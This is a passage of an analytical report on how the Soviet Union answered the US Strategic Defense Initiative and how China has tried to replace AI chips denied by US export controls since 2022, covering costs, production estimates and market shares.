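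The package had two parts, divided along ministry lines. The Ministry of Radio Industry, which had long worked on missile defence and early warning, ran D-20, a programme of ground-based defences. Its central project was the A-135 system around Moscow, which the ABM Treaty allowed. D-20 also included the mobile S-550, meant to protect especially important sites, and Sambo, meant to destroy warheads just above a missile silo, apparently with a burst of metal rods.

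The Ministry of General Machine Building, which made missiles and spacecraft, ran SK-1000, which looked more like SDI. It included research on beam weapons against missiles and several projects to destroy satellites: Skif, a laser in orbit; Kaskad, a satellite armed with interceptor rockets; Kamin, a set of space mines that would wait near their targets; and Naryad-V, an interceptor to be launched from a silo on a converted ballistic missile. The ministry also put nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite project into SK-1000, including the Mir space station.

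On paper, the Soviet Union was racing the United States on a huge scale, at an estimated cost that Hoffman puts in the tens of billions of rubles, but much of the work predated SDI. Designers had begun Skif and Kaskad in 1976, and the government had first approved A-135 in 1978. According to Hoffman, some of the projects lacked a purpose or were nearly defunct, and their sponsors hoped to revive them. SDI gave the ministries a justification for funding that was hard for a new leader to refuse.

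Soviet weapons designers could also win support for projects by pointing to American weapons outside SDI. In November 1984 the government approved Kontakt, a rocket that a MiG-31 fighter would fire at satellites. The United States had tested a similar weapon on an F-15 two weeks earlier, and the designers argued that their country needed whatever the Americans had. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the main Soviet space science institute, later said that "if Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it". The military and political leaders who thought missile defences dangerous had little to propose instead in 1985, because arms control had stalled.

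American intelligence saw some of this at the time. The CIA's *Soviet SDI Response Options* (1987) reports that funding for "space defense" research rose fivefold in 1984, while overall spending on science did not change. It also reports that Gorbachev asked ten other communist countries at a meeting in December 1985 to help with research to counter SDI. But by November 1987 the agency had found no major new weapons purchases in response to the American programme.

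### Reykjavik and the failure of Skif-DM

Skif shows how quickly the policy changed. Its laser was far behind schedule, so in 1984 the ministry settled for a demonstration craft with a weaker laser, unsuited to attacking satellites. The July 1985 decision called for a flight in 1986, which left too little time to build even that craft. Engineers therefore built Skif-DM, which was at first little more than a dummy. It was 37 metres long, weighed about 80 tons, and was to launch on the first flight of Energiya, a new heavy rocket. They later added a radar and a low-power laser for tracking targets, targets to release in orbit, and equipment to test the exhaust of a future laser weapon.

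At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev and Reagan came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons, but Reagan refused to keep SDI in the laboratory for ten years. In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, regards the failure to agree as needless because the technology was so immature that researchers could have kept busy in their laboratories for a decade.

Gorbachev's briefing papers before the summit stated that the Soviet Union was four or five years behind in the components of a space-based defence and that the Americans were aiming for a shield that would let through at most 0.1 per cent of missiles. He had to weigh these claims against Velikhov's sceptical advice. Yonas suspects that Gorbachev also wanted the limit in order to stop his own space-weapons industry. This is partly conjecture, but in a short summary of the archives, Podvig (2013) similarly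 argues that Gorbachev could not easily restrain the defence industry while SDI continued, so he was in effect asking the Americans for help.

After Reykjavik, a Soviet weapons test in orbit would have been embarrassing. In February 1987 the commission in charge of the flight cancelled the experiments that looked most like weapons work, including the release and tracking of targets. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved the launch only at the last moment. Energiya performed well on 15 May 1987, but a guidance error pointed Skif-DM the wrong way when it fired its engines, and the spacecraft fell into the Pacific. By September all work on Skif-DM's successor had stopped, although nobody had formally cancelled the project. Podvig also finds no sign that work on SK-1000's other beam weapons continued after 1987.

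The leadership had turned against the project before the launch, so the launch's failure was not the main cause. A successful flight might have given the ministry a stronger case for continuing, and it would certainly have made Soviet demands for a ban on space weapons harder to defend.

### How the countermeasures would have worked

On 14 October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit ended, the Politburo asked the military and the defence industry to speed up work on ways to defeat an American missile shield. The military and industry presented two programmes the following July, and the leadership approved them soon afterwards. Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") would help missiles get past the shield, and Kontseptsiya-R would attack the shield's satellites. Several projects in the programmes dated from 1984 or earlier, but the Soviet Union now had a full plan that mostly used technology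 it already understood.

Many of the measures exploited the boost phase, when a missile is most exposed:

- New engines would burn for a shorter time. The defence would have fewer seconds in which to fire, and the engines would shut down at a lower altitude, where the air protects a missile from some space weapons.
- The missile would rotate in flight. A laser has to heat one patch of the casing until it fails, and rotation spreads the heat around the body. A heat-absorbing coating would add to the effect.
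- A "modular" missile would carry several second stages in place of one. The large R-36M2, which NATO called the SS-18, would have had eight, and the RT-23UTTKh between five and ten. The single target would split into many while the engines were still burning.

After the boost phase, decoys would force the defence to track many objects and pick out the real warheads. Designers also looked for ways to blind the sensors and make real warheads harder to detect, and some warheads would manoeuvre. The most ambitious idea was a gliding warhead called Albatros. An ordinary warhead coasts high above the atmosphere on a predictable path, but Albatros would have flown most of the way inside the atmosphere, where it would have been harder to see and the satellites' weapons would have been less effective.

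The Soviet Union also planned to protect missiles on the ground, because SDI was most dangerous when combined with an American first strike. Designers proposed strengthening the R-36M2's silos to withstand 300 times normal air pressure. They also studied moving missiles among many shelters, so that an attacker would not know which to hit, and placing small missiles close together under a short-range defence.

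Kontseptsiya-R relied on the fact that any defence in orbit is vulnerable because satellites are expensive and travel on predictable paths. Its main weapons were Kontakt and IS-MU, an improved version of a ground-launched interceptor that the Soviet Union had possessed since the 1970s. Naryad-V, from the SK-1000 programme, served the same purpose and could reach much higher orbits, including those of communications and early-warning satellites. Because it would use ordinary missile silos, planners at one point discussed deploying as many as a hundred.

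A cruder countermeasure was to build more warheads than the shield could intercept. Kataev recorded a proposal to put 38 warheads on each SS-18 missile, which then carried ten. Hoffman reports that Gorbachev did not approve it.

### Was it cheaper to counter SDI than to copy it?

Soviet officials said publicly that they could defeat SDI quickly and at little cost. The best Soviet estimate of that cost covers only some of the countermeasures. Podvig writes in his 2013 summary that countermeasures would have cost no more than five per cent of the Soviet imitation of SDI, but the underlying estimate, which he gives in his longer article, is for Kontseptsiya-R alone and leaves out the missile improvements. It put Kontseptsiya-R at about five per cent of the cost of D-20 and less than one per cent of the cost of SK-1000. The comparison with SK-1000 is also a poor one, because SK-1000 included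 most of the Soviet space programme.

American estimates give mixed support to the idea that the Soviet Union could counter the Strategic Defense Initiative cheaply. Lambeth and Lewis thought that offsetting a shield of space-based interceptors might cost the Soviet Union the equivalent of $12 billion over two decades, and that copying it could cost at least ten times as much. The CIA priced the responses separately and was less sure they would be cheap.

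| Response | CIA estimate of cost, in 1982 rubles |
|---|---|
| Enough new long-range missiles to overwhelm the shield | 73 billion over ten years, about twice what it otherwise expected |
| More bombers and cruise missiles, which fly beneath the shield | 33 billion over ten years, about two and a half times what it otherwise expected |
| Anti-satellite interceptors based on the ground | Under 10 billion for a few hundred; about 25 billion for 1,200 |
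| About sixty space mines | 6 billion |
| A nationwide Soviet missile defence based on the ground | 50 billion |

On these figures, attacking satellites was by far the cheapest option, while overwhelming the shield with extra missiles could cost more than a ground-based defence of the whole country. The agency did not judge whether any of these forces would have been effective. Its estimate for missiles is so high partly because it assumed that the Soviet Union would buy far more of them, whereas the Protivodeystviye planners mostly meant to improve the next generation of missiles, which was due in the mid-1990s anyway. That made the response cheaper and let the leadership wait to see whether the United States would build anything.

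### What was built

The Soviet Union adopted none of the Protivodeystviye measures. They were contingency plans in case arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty, and neither happened before the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The projects that lasted longest were practical and fairly cheap.

| Project | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Skif laser satellite | Test craft lost in May 1987; work stopped by September |
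| Modular missile; new shelters and close-packed silos | Stayed on paper |
| A-135 defence of Moscow | Entered experimental service in December 1989; all interceptors in place by 1992 |
| IS-MU anti-satellite interceptor | In service from April 1991 to August 1993 |
| Naryad-V anti-satellite interceptor | One test flight in November 1990, without reaching orbit; its upper stage became a space booster |
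| Kontakt, Kaskad and Kamin | Still alive in 1990; probably ended soon after the Soviet collapse |
| Albatros gliding warhead | Its missile was cancelled in 1989; the glider flew twice in 1990 and again in 2004 |
| Universal missile, later Topol-M | Russia deployed the first two in 1997 |

Work from Albatros, a project to build a missile and a glider, continued longer than work from the other Soviet responses. The leadership rejected the missile in September 1989, but the design bureau kept the glider. The missile work continued as Universal, a new single-warhead design, which a Moscow institute turned into the Topol-M after the Soviet collapse. Russia tested the glider again in February 2004, and by then officials presented it as an answer to a new American missile defence. Avangard, which descends from that glider, entered service at the end of 2019, more than thirty years after the original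 decision to develop Albatros.

Podvig concludes that SDI prompted several Soviet projects to build better missiles. Supporters of SDI had hoped that doubt about whether missiles would get through would discourage the Soviet Union from investing in them. The case for Podvig's conclusion is strongest for Albatros, a missile that its designers promoted as a way to get past SDI's defenses. But the designers also wanted a long-range missile to work on, because theirs was the only Soviet missile bureau without one in development.

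### Did SDI force Soviet concessions?

Scholars disagree about SDI's role in ending the Cold War. Lazzari's *The Strategic Defense Initiative and the End of the Cold War* (2008) groups their views into three: SDI was a primary cause, it delayed the end, or it helped but was secondary.

The historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Yonas quotes, wrote that SDI "may well have pushed [the Soviets] over the edge". In this view, Reagan moved the competition into computing, sensors and electronics, where the Soviet Union was weakest, and Gorbachev had to make peace because he could not afford to compete. Some direct evidence supports this. Before Reykjavik, Gorbachev told colleagues that a new round of the arms race would be beyond Soviet strength and that the Soviet Union would lose it. Lambeth and Lewis also called SDI "pivotal" in bringing the Soviet Union back to the Geneva talks in 1985.

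The archives do not support the claim that SDI brought the Soviet Union back to arms talks in Geneva. According to Podvig, Soviet estimates took no specific account of SDI until about 1985, after the two governments had agreed to resume talks. Soviet negotiators did insist on discussing space weapons, and the United States agreed to do so, but the Soviets had long believed that cuts in missiles were impossible without limits on defences. Their positions on missiles hardly changed from 1983.

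The evidence on actual spending also counts against the first camp. Most of the new projects never got beyond paper, and the expensive ones had begun before SDI. Podvig therefore thinks it unlikely that the programmes measurably strained the economy. The CIA, which had every reason to look for signs of strain, reached the same view in *The Soviet Negotiating Position on SDI* (1987). It found that the Soviet Union had so far responded with extra research money, and that this had not held back Gorbachev's plans to modernize industry.

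Gorbachev may have worried about what a response to SDI would cost. The CIA expected that a large response would need the same scarce microelectronics and advanced machine tools as his industrial plans. Podvig doubts that such worries mattered much before 1988, because they were not prominent in Kataev's records until then. But Kataev worked for the party department that oversaw the arms industry, and its meetings are a poor guide to what worried the general secretary. Gorbachev's remark before Reykjavik suggests that the cost was on his mind, although he was speaking of the arms race as a whole.

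The second camp's main evidence is the Reykjavik summit, where the dispute over SDI blocked very large nuclear cuts. In early 1987, Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He and Reagan signed the treaty in Washington that December. It abolished a class of weapons that included the American Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20, and it placed no limits on SDI.

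Some accounts credit the change to the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had just returned from internal exile and criticized the Soviet position at a Moscow forum that February. Westwick doubts that one man could have changed Soviet policy, and he notes that the change was only partial. Soviet negotiators tied SDI to cuts in long-range missiles until 1989. Podvig gives more weight to the countermeasures, which reassured the leadership that it could safely reduce its forces. The leadership approved the countermeasure programmes in the summer of 1987, months after Gorbachev changed course, which weakens that explanation. But a January 1987 memorandum in Kataev's papers sets out many of the same measures and discusses a possible American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, so the reassuring analysis may have reached Gorbachev in time.

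SDI was also weakening. Congress was cutting the programme's budget requests, and Lambeth and Lewis noticed that Soviet statements became calmer as its troubles grew. By 1989 its managers had turned from beam weapons to small interceptor rockets, which could not hit targets on the ground, and this removed one of the Soviet fears that Westwick describes.

Lazzari sides with the third camp. He argues that Gorbachev would probably have sought an end to the Cold War without SDI, because of a growing economic crisis and domestic politics, and that SDI gave him one more incentive to negotiate. This fits the evidence on Gorbachev's motives fairly well. But the second camp is more persuasive about the course of the talks, because SDI gave Soviet hardliners a reason to refuse cuts, and the largest agreements came after Gorbachev stopped demanding limits on it. It is impossible to know what he might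 have conceded without SDI.

### Was force considered?

Neither Podvig nor Hoffman reports any proposal to attack the American programme while it was still in the research stage, and the CIA's 1987 list of possible Soviet responses doesn't include one. The agency expected Moscow to keep trying to stop SDI through arms control and Western public opinion, and to delay expensive military decisions until the five-year plan that began in 1991.

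The plans for anti-satellite weapons came closer to the use of force than any other Soviet plans. The weapons were meant to attack an American defence already in orbit, probably during a war or on the brink of one. Podvig reports no decision about when they would be fired, so in theory they could have been used for a preventive attack on a partly built defence, but nothing in Soviet conduct suggests such an intention. The Soviet Union already had a working anti-satellite weapon in 1983, and five months after Reagan's speech it announced that it would stop testing it. When the Foreign Ministry tried to end the IS-MU project in 1989 and 1990, the defence industry replied that the country might need the weapon to destroy American missile-defence satellites or to use in negotiations.

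Kataev's papers cannot settle whether the Soviet Union planned sabotage or a surprise attack, because such a plan would more likely be in the files of the General Staff or the KGB, which are mostly closed. They do show that the most alarmed officials, largely the people who designed missiles, lasers and spacecraft, used the American threat to ask for larger budgets.

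## How has China tried to replace the chips it was denied?

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, published rules cutting Chinese companies off from the best AI chips. The last of the rules took effect on 21 October, which gave China two weeks to react, whereas Soviet leaders had years to decide how to answer a missile shield that did not yet exist. China's main response has been to make its own chips, but these could not fill the gap quickly, so its companies have also stockpiled, smuggled and rented foreign chips, and tried to get by with fewer.

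### What the October 2022 rules restricted

Training a large AI model means repeatedly multiplying enormous tables of numbers, and thousands of chips share the work. Each chip must calculate quickly and exchange data quickly with the others. BIS restricted chips that reached set thresholds for both speeds. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, the thresholds ruled out anything as capable as the A100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2020. The restrictions also covered chips made abroad with American technology, so Chinese designers could no longer order equivalents from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's chips.

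BIS restricted chipmaking tools as well. American suppliers now needed a licence to equip any Chinese plant that made processors at the 16 or 14 nm generation or better, or the more advanced kinds of memory. (Labels such as "14 nm" and "7 nm" once measured part of a transistor. They now just name successive generations, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits.)

The rules also required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before helping such a plant make chips, even if they brought no American equipment. Chipmaking machines need constant attention from engineers who know them, and American toolmakers pulled staff out of Chinese plants within days.

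Each restriction made the others harder to evade, because a ban on chips alone would have pushed China to make its own with American tools. The main gap in the restrictions was that ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan also sold advanced chipmaking machines. The Dutch government already kept ASML from selling China its best machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, but ASML could still sell older models.

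### How the controls changed

Nvidia soon designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, with slower data links that kept them under US export limits. The US government then tightened the limits and has kept changing the rules since.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July–September 2023 | Japan and then the Netherlands restrict exports of advanced chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | The United States tightens its chip limits and catches the A800 and H800; Nvidia turns to a weaker chip, the H20 |
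| December 2024 | The United States restricts high-bandwidth memory, which leading AI chips need |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme; in May the Trump administration says it will not enforce it |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, which halts sales |
| July–August 2025 | The administration reverses itself and allows H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
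| December 2025 | President Trump says approved Chinese customers may buy the H200, a much stronger chip |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to judge H200 applications case by case; the chips pass through the United States, which collects a 25 per cent tariff |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping the H200 to China; BIS restricts rented computing and chip exports to five more countries |

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long-term expansion of the controls "in fits and starts". American policy on the H20 chip changed direction twice in about three months, and for a Chinese company planning a data centre, these reversals may have mattered as much as the overall expansion.

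As of December 2026, the H200 arrangement is in doubt. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that on 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of that generation to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits, except for cut-down versions that comply with the rules.

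### Self-sufficiency before and after 2022

China had wanted its own chip industry long before US restrictions made the need urgent. In 2014 the government set up a national investment fund for semiconductors, usually called the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan. A year later its industrial plan *Made in China 2025* called for the country to produce 70 per cent of the chips it needed by 2025. A second fund followed in 2019 with about 204 billion yuan.

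American pressure also began before the October rules. The United States restricted sales to the telecoms company Huawei in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC in 2020, so Huawei had a two-year start in learning to do without foreign suppliers. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was selling a simple 7 nm chip for mining cryptocurrency by July 2022, three months before the rules. Some of what China has achieved since the rules would have happened without them.

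After 2022 the state spent more on chips and set more rules on what companies could buy. A third Big Fund, launched in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), matched the first two combined. Reuters reported late in 2025 that Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from new data centres built with state money and was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. The equipment rule gave a guaranteed market to toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC, which had struggled to get Chinese plants to try their machines.

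Huawei came to organize much of this effort. It designs the Ascend, the leading Chinese AI chip, and The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) describes the company as heading Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei is also building its own chip plants and working with SMIC on manufacturing methods.

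The export controls probably changed demand for Chinese chips more than supply. Before 2022 the government could subsidize these chips, but Chinese internet companies had little reason to use them while Nvidia's were better and came with mature software. Once the best foreign chips were banned or their supply became unreliable, these companies had to help make the domestic ones work.

### Making advanced chips with older machines

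A chipmaker prints circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. The light's wavelength limits how fine the pattern can be. EUV machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the best machines SMIC can use work with deep ultraviolet light at 193 nanometres. A single exposure on these deep ultraviolet machines cannot print lines much less than 80 nanometres apart, but the finest layers of a 7 nm chip need lines roughly half as far apart.

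SMIC works around its lack of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines by patterning the same layer repeatedly. It can split a dense pattern between two masks, printing the second set of lines in the gaps left by the first. It can also use a single mask to print a line, coat the line's sides with a thin film and then dissolve the original line, which leaves two narrow walls in its place. Repeating the process gives four. The technique is well proven, since TSMC made its first 7 nm chips without EUV in 2018 before moving to EUV machines.

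Every extra pass takes time on scarce equipment and adds a chance of misalignment or dirt. If a process needed thirty extra steps and each spoiled one chip in a hundred, about a quarter of the chips would be lost. Losses are higher for AI chips because they are large. In a simple model, the share of good chips is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area in square centimetres.

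Huawei seems to have designed around this problem. Its 910C, the main Ascend chip of 2025, joins two pieces of silicon, called dies, of about 665 square millimetres each. The newer Ascend 950 uses two of about 400 each. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing power, thinks Huawei probably did this to improve yield, because TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. With an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the formula gives 26 per cent good dies at the larger size and 45 per cent at the smaller one. The drawback is that the 950 has less raw processing power than the 910C, by McGuire's calculation.

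According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's latest chips fits 224 million. Some analysts class N+3 as 7 nm and others as 5 nm. SMIC's next process should be only about 20 per cent denser, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead through 2030.

To escape this limit, China would need to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype early that year, with Huawei coordinating the companies and institutes involved. The machine generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government aimed to reach that point by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. The machine would also have to run reliably around the clock, which took ASML many years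 to achieve. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese EUV machines will be available before 2030.

### The memory shortage

China's shortage of memory may now be worse than its shortage of processors. A large AI model has to fetch billions of stored numbers for each word it produces, so a fast processor sits idle if its memory can't keep up. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory dies right beside the processor and connecting the two with thousands of tiny wires. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the best HBM. The December 2024 rule cut China off from their latest products.

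SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei would need at most 20,000 of them to make millions of Ascend dies. On those figures, Huawei could have far more processors than it has memory for. McGuire, however, suggests that SMIC may have made few or none of the 910-series dies. Both agree that a shortage of memory has limited the number of finished chips.

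CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is about two generations behind in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and was making very little of it at the start of 2026. Huawei responded by making two versions of its 950 chip. The 950PR is meant for processing a user's request, which takes a lot of calculation but less memory traffic, and it probably uses slower, more plentiful memory. The 950DT uses scarce HBM and is meant for generating the answer.

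Epoch AI's estimate of where the memory for Huawei's 2026 chips comes from shows how far indigenization has got:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

A third of the chips depend on foreign memory, and only about one in six uses Chinese HBM. The exact mix is uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the old stockpile in 2026, so 2027 should be a harder test of Chinese production.

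### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented computers

Chinese companies used gaps in the export controls to stockpile equipment and chips. In the first half of 2024, almost half of ASML's machine sales went to China, mostly for making older kinds of chips. According to McGuire, TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024 in breach of the rules. Each Ascend 910C chip uses two dies, so that would be enough for nearly 1.5 million of them, a large share of all the AI chips Huawei has sold.

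Smugglers also bring in finished chips. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, according to a person familiar with the trade cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Servers with the newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. The Straits Times describes the smuggled quantities of Nvidia's best chips as modest. The high prices are consistent with that, although strong demand would also raise them. The scale remains uncertain because the trade is secret. In November 2026, Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked for records on whether officials had mishandled an investigation into the possible diversion of chips through the company Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules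 as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips could rent them in data centres in Malaysia or Singapore, which was easier and, for four years, largely legal. Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. The limit is equivalent to roughly 750 H200s, and linked data centres count as one. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round the ban on physical shipments. Existing providers have 90 days, until February 2027, to get a licence, so it is too early to know how much computing Chinese companies will lose.

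Chinese developers have also learned to train models with fewer chips. The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. The company trained it on 2,048 H800s, chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the first export limits. The model has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned) but uses only 37 billion of them for any one word. The engineers also stored many numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16 and scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data crossed the slow links between them. The final training run cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding earlier experiments.

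At best, these efficiency gains only partly make up for the chips China was denied, because DeepSeek published its methods and a rival with more chips can use them too. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint.

### Why Beijing turned down chips it could buy

In July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors.

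McGuire, writing in December 2025, thought the refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win permission for better chips. Trump approved one, the H200, that month, but Beijing then restricted it as well, which is hard to explain as a tactic for obtaining it. In July 2026 the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first approved deliveries followed in August. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

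Fear of dependence explains more of this conduct. Orders for Nvidia chips take business from Huawei, and chipmakers improve partly by producing in volume and hearing from demanding customers. Programmers who write for Nvidia's software also find it hard to switch away. Washington can stop any supply it permits, as it did with the H20 in April 2025, so an American promise of steady supply would be hard to believe, which is a small commercial version of the commitment problem.

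Beijing still allows some purchases of American chips. In July 2026 officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. This distinction makes sense because Chinese chips are weakest at training. Several large internet companies have each received about 10,000 H200s.

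By early November about 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, AsiaOne reports, citing two people familiar with the matter. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion in sales of these products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would come to only $4,000 for each chip in the stockpile. Either Nvidia booked most of the sales elsewhere or the estimate is too high.

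Whatever its true size, the refusal deprives China of substantial computing power. McGuire estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in a year until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies still want foreign chips, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the rules. The government is accepting a shortage in the hope of building a stronger chip industry, and the country's technology companies bear most of the burden.

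### How far China has got

Huawei's output has grown quickly, from about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 to an expected 1.5 million in 2026. McGuire had treated 800,000 as an extreme assumption, twice the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia as follows:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their combined computing power, measured in Nvidia H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
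| Peak speed of a leading chip, in quadrillion low-precision operations a second | 2 | 13.5 |
| Memory speed of the same chip, in terabytes a second | 4 | 8 |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but together they provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power. The gap may be even wider in practice, because Nvidia's better software gets more work out of each chip.

Estimates of the Ascend 950's speed differ depending on the number format used. Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between Nvidia's H100 and H200, while Epoch AI rates the 950 at about half an H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. The 950 looks faster when its speed is measured with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 does not support. With 8-bit numbers on both chips, the H100 is about twice as fast.

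Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by wiring many of them together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips and can outperform a standard Nvidia rack of 72, though Tom's Hardware reports that it uses nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia equipment. That is a reasonable tradeoff for China, which has plenty of electricity, but larger systems also use more chips, which are in short supply.

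Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen fast. The company claims to have held 95 per cent before the sanctions. The market research firm IDC put its share at 55 per cent in 2025, against 41 per cent for Chinese makers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips there, or 34 per cent of the total, and Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28 per cent, as TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports. Huawei's chairman has since said that its Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, according to the Russian site ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC's figures put Nvidia ahead in the first half of the year, but Huawei could have overtaken it since.

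Another research firm, TrendForce, puts the foreign share lower. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that all foreign suppliers together will have 21 per cent of the AI server market in 2026, down from 34 per cent in 2025. IDC gave Nvidia alone 55 per cent for 2025, so the two firms are clearly counting different things and their figures are not comparable.

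Unit counts also don't show how much computing power each side supplied. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted. The omission matters because an H200 has more than six times the processing power of an H20. If Kessler was right that almost no H200s had arrived by July, most of the 678,000 were probably weaker chips, and Huawei may already have supplied more computing power than Nvidia did through legal sales.

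China still depends on foreign chips to train advanced AI. The Straits Times reports that leading developers such as DeepSeek train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use more domestic ones to run them. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half of Epoch AI's estimate of the chip's 2026 production. Huawei recently raised the chip's price by 60 per cent, blaming a shortage of components. The big internet companies have ordered Nvidia graphics cards with a total sticker price above $35 billion, nearly three times the $12 billion that Huawei expects to earn from AI chips this year.

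### Did the controls backfire?

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, was the best-known critic of the controls. He argued that they forced his company to give up a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him calling the loss of that market "a disservice to our country". Nvidia had an obvious interest in making this argument, but Huawei now has customers, revenue and engineering experience that it would have struggled to win if Nvidia's chips had been freely available.

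McGuire estimates that, even on an aggressive forecast, Huawei would produce 5 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Epoch AI, using later data, reaches a similar result for 2026. Huawei can take over the Chinese market and still fall further behind Nvidia, because China is short of chips and Nvidia is improving faster.

Market share shows who sells to Chinese companies, but it can overstate China's progress, because a country could reach 100 per cent self-sufficiency simply by cutting off imports and making do with less. Chinese developers have considerably more to work with than the 4 per cent figure from comparing Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide output suggests. Nvidia's chips are spread among customers in many countries, while China also has other domestic suppliers, legal imports, smuggled chips and rented computers. A single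 developer also needs only enough computing power for its own models.

McGuire also notes that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, which he attributes to China's lack of chips. The shortage is surely part of the reason, but the American companies are also much richer, so some of the gap would probably exist without controls.

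The disagreement is over what China would have done if Washington had kept allowing sales of the chips. The Big Funds and *Made in China 2025* suggest that Beijing would have tried to replace Nvidia eventually. Its refusal of the H200 also suggests this, though by 2026 four years of restrictions had given it good reason to distrust American supplies. The controls probably sped up the Chinese industry by giving it customers, and slowed it down by denying it tools and memory. So far the slowdown looks larger than the boost for the most advanced chips, where the tools matter most.

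The forecasts do not show that balance changing soon. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI expects that its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as China's entire usable supply in 2028 would raise this to only about 11 per cent. In the longer term, Huawei plans to use a technique called LogicFolding, which stacks layers of circuits vertically to fit in more transistors without EUV. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship its own stacked chips.

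## How has China put pressure on the United States in return?

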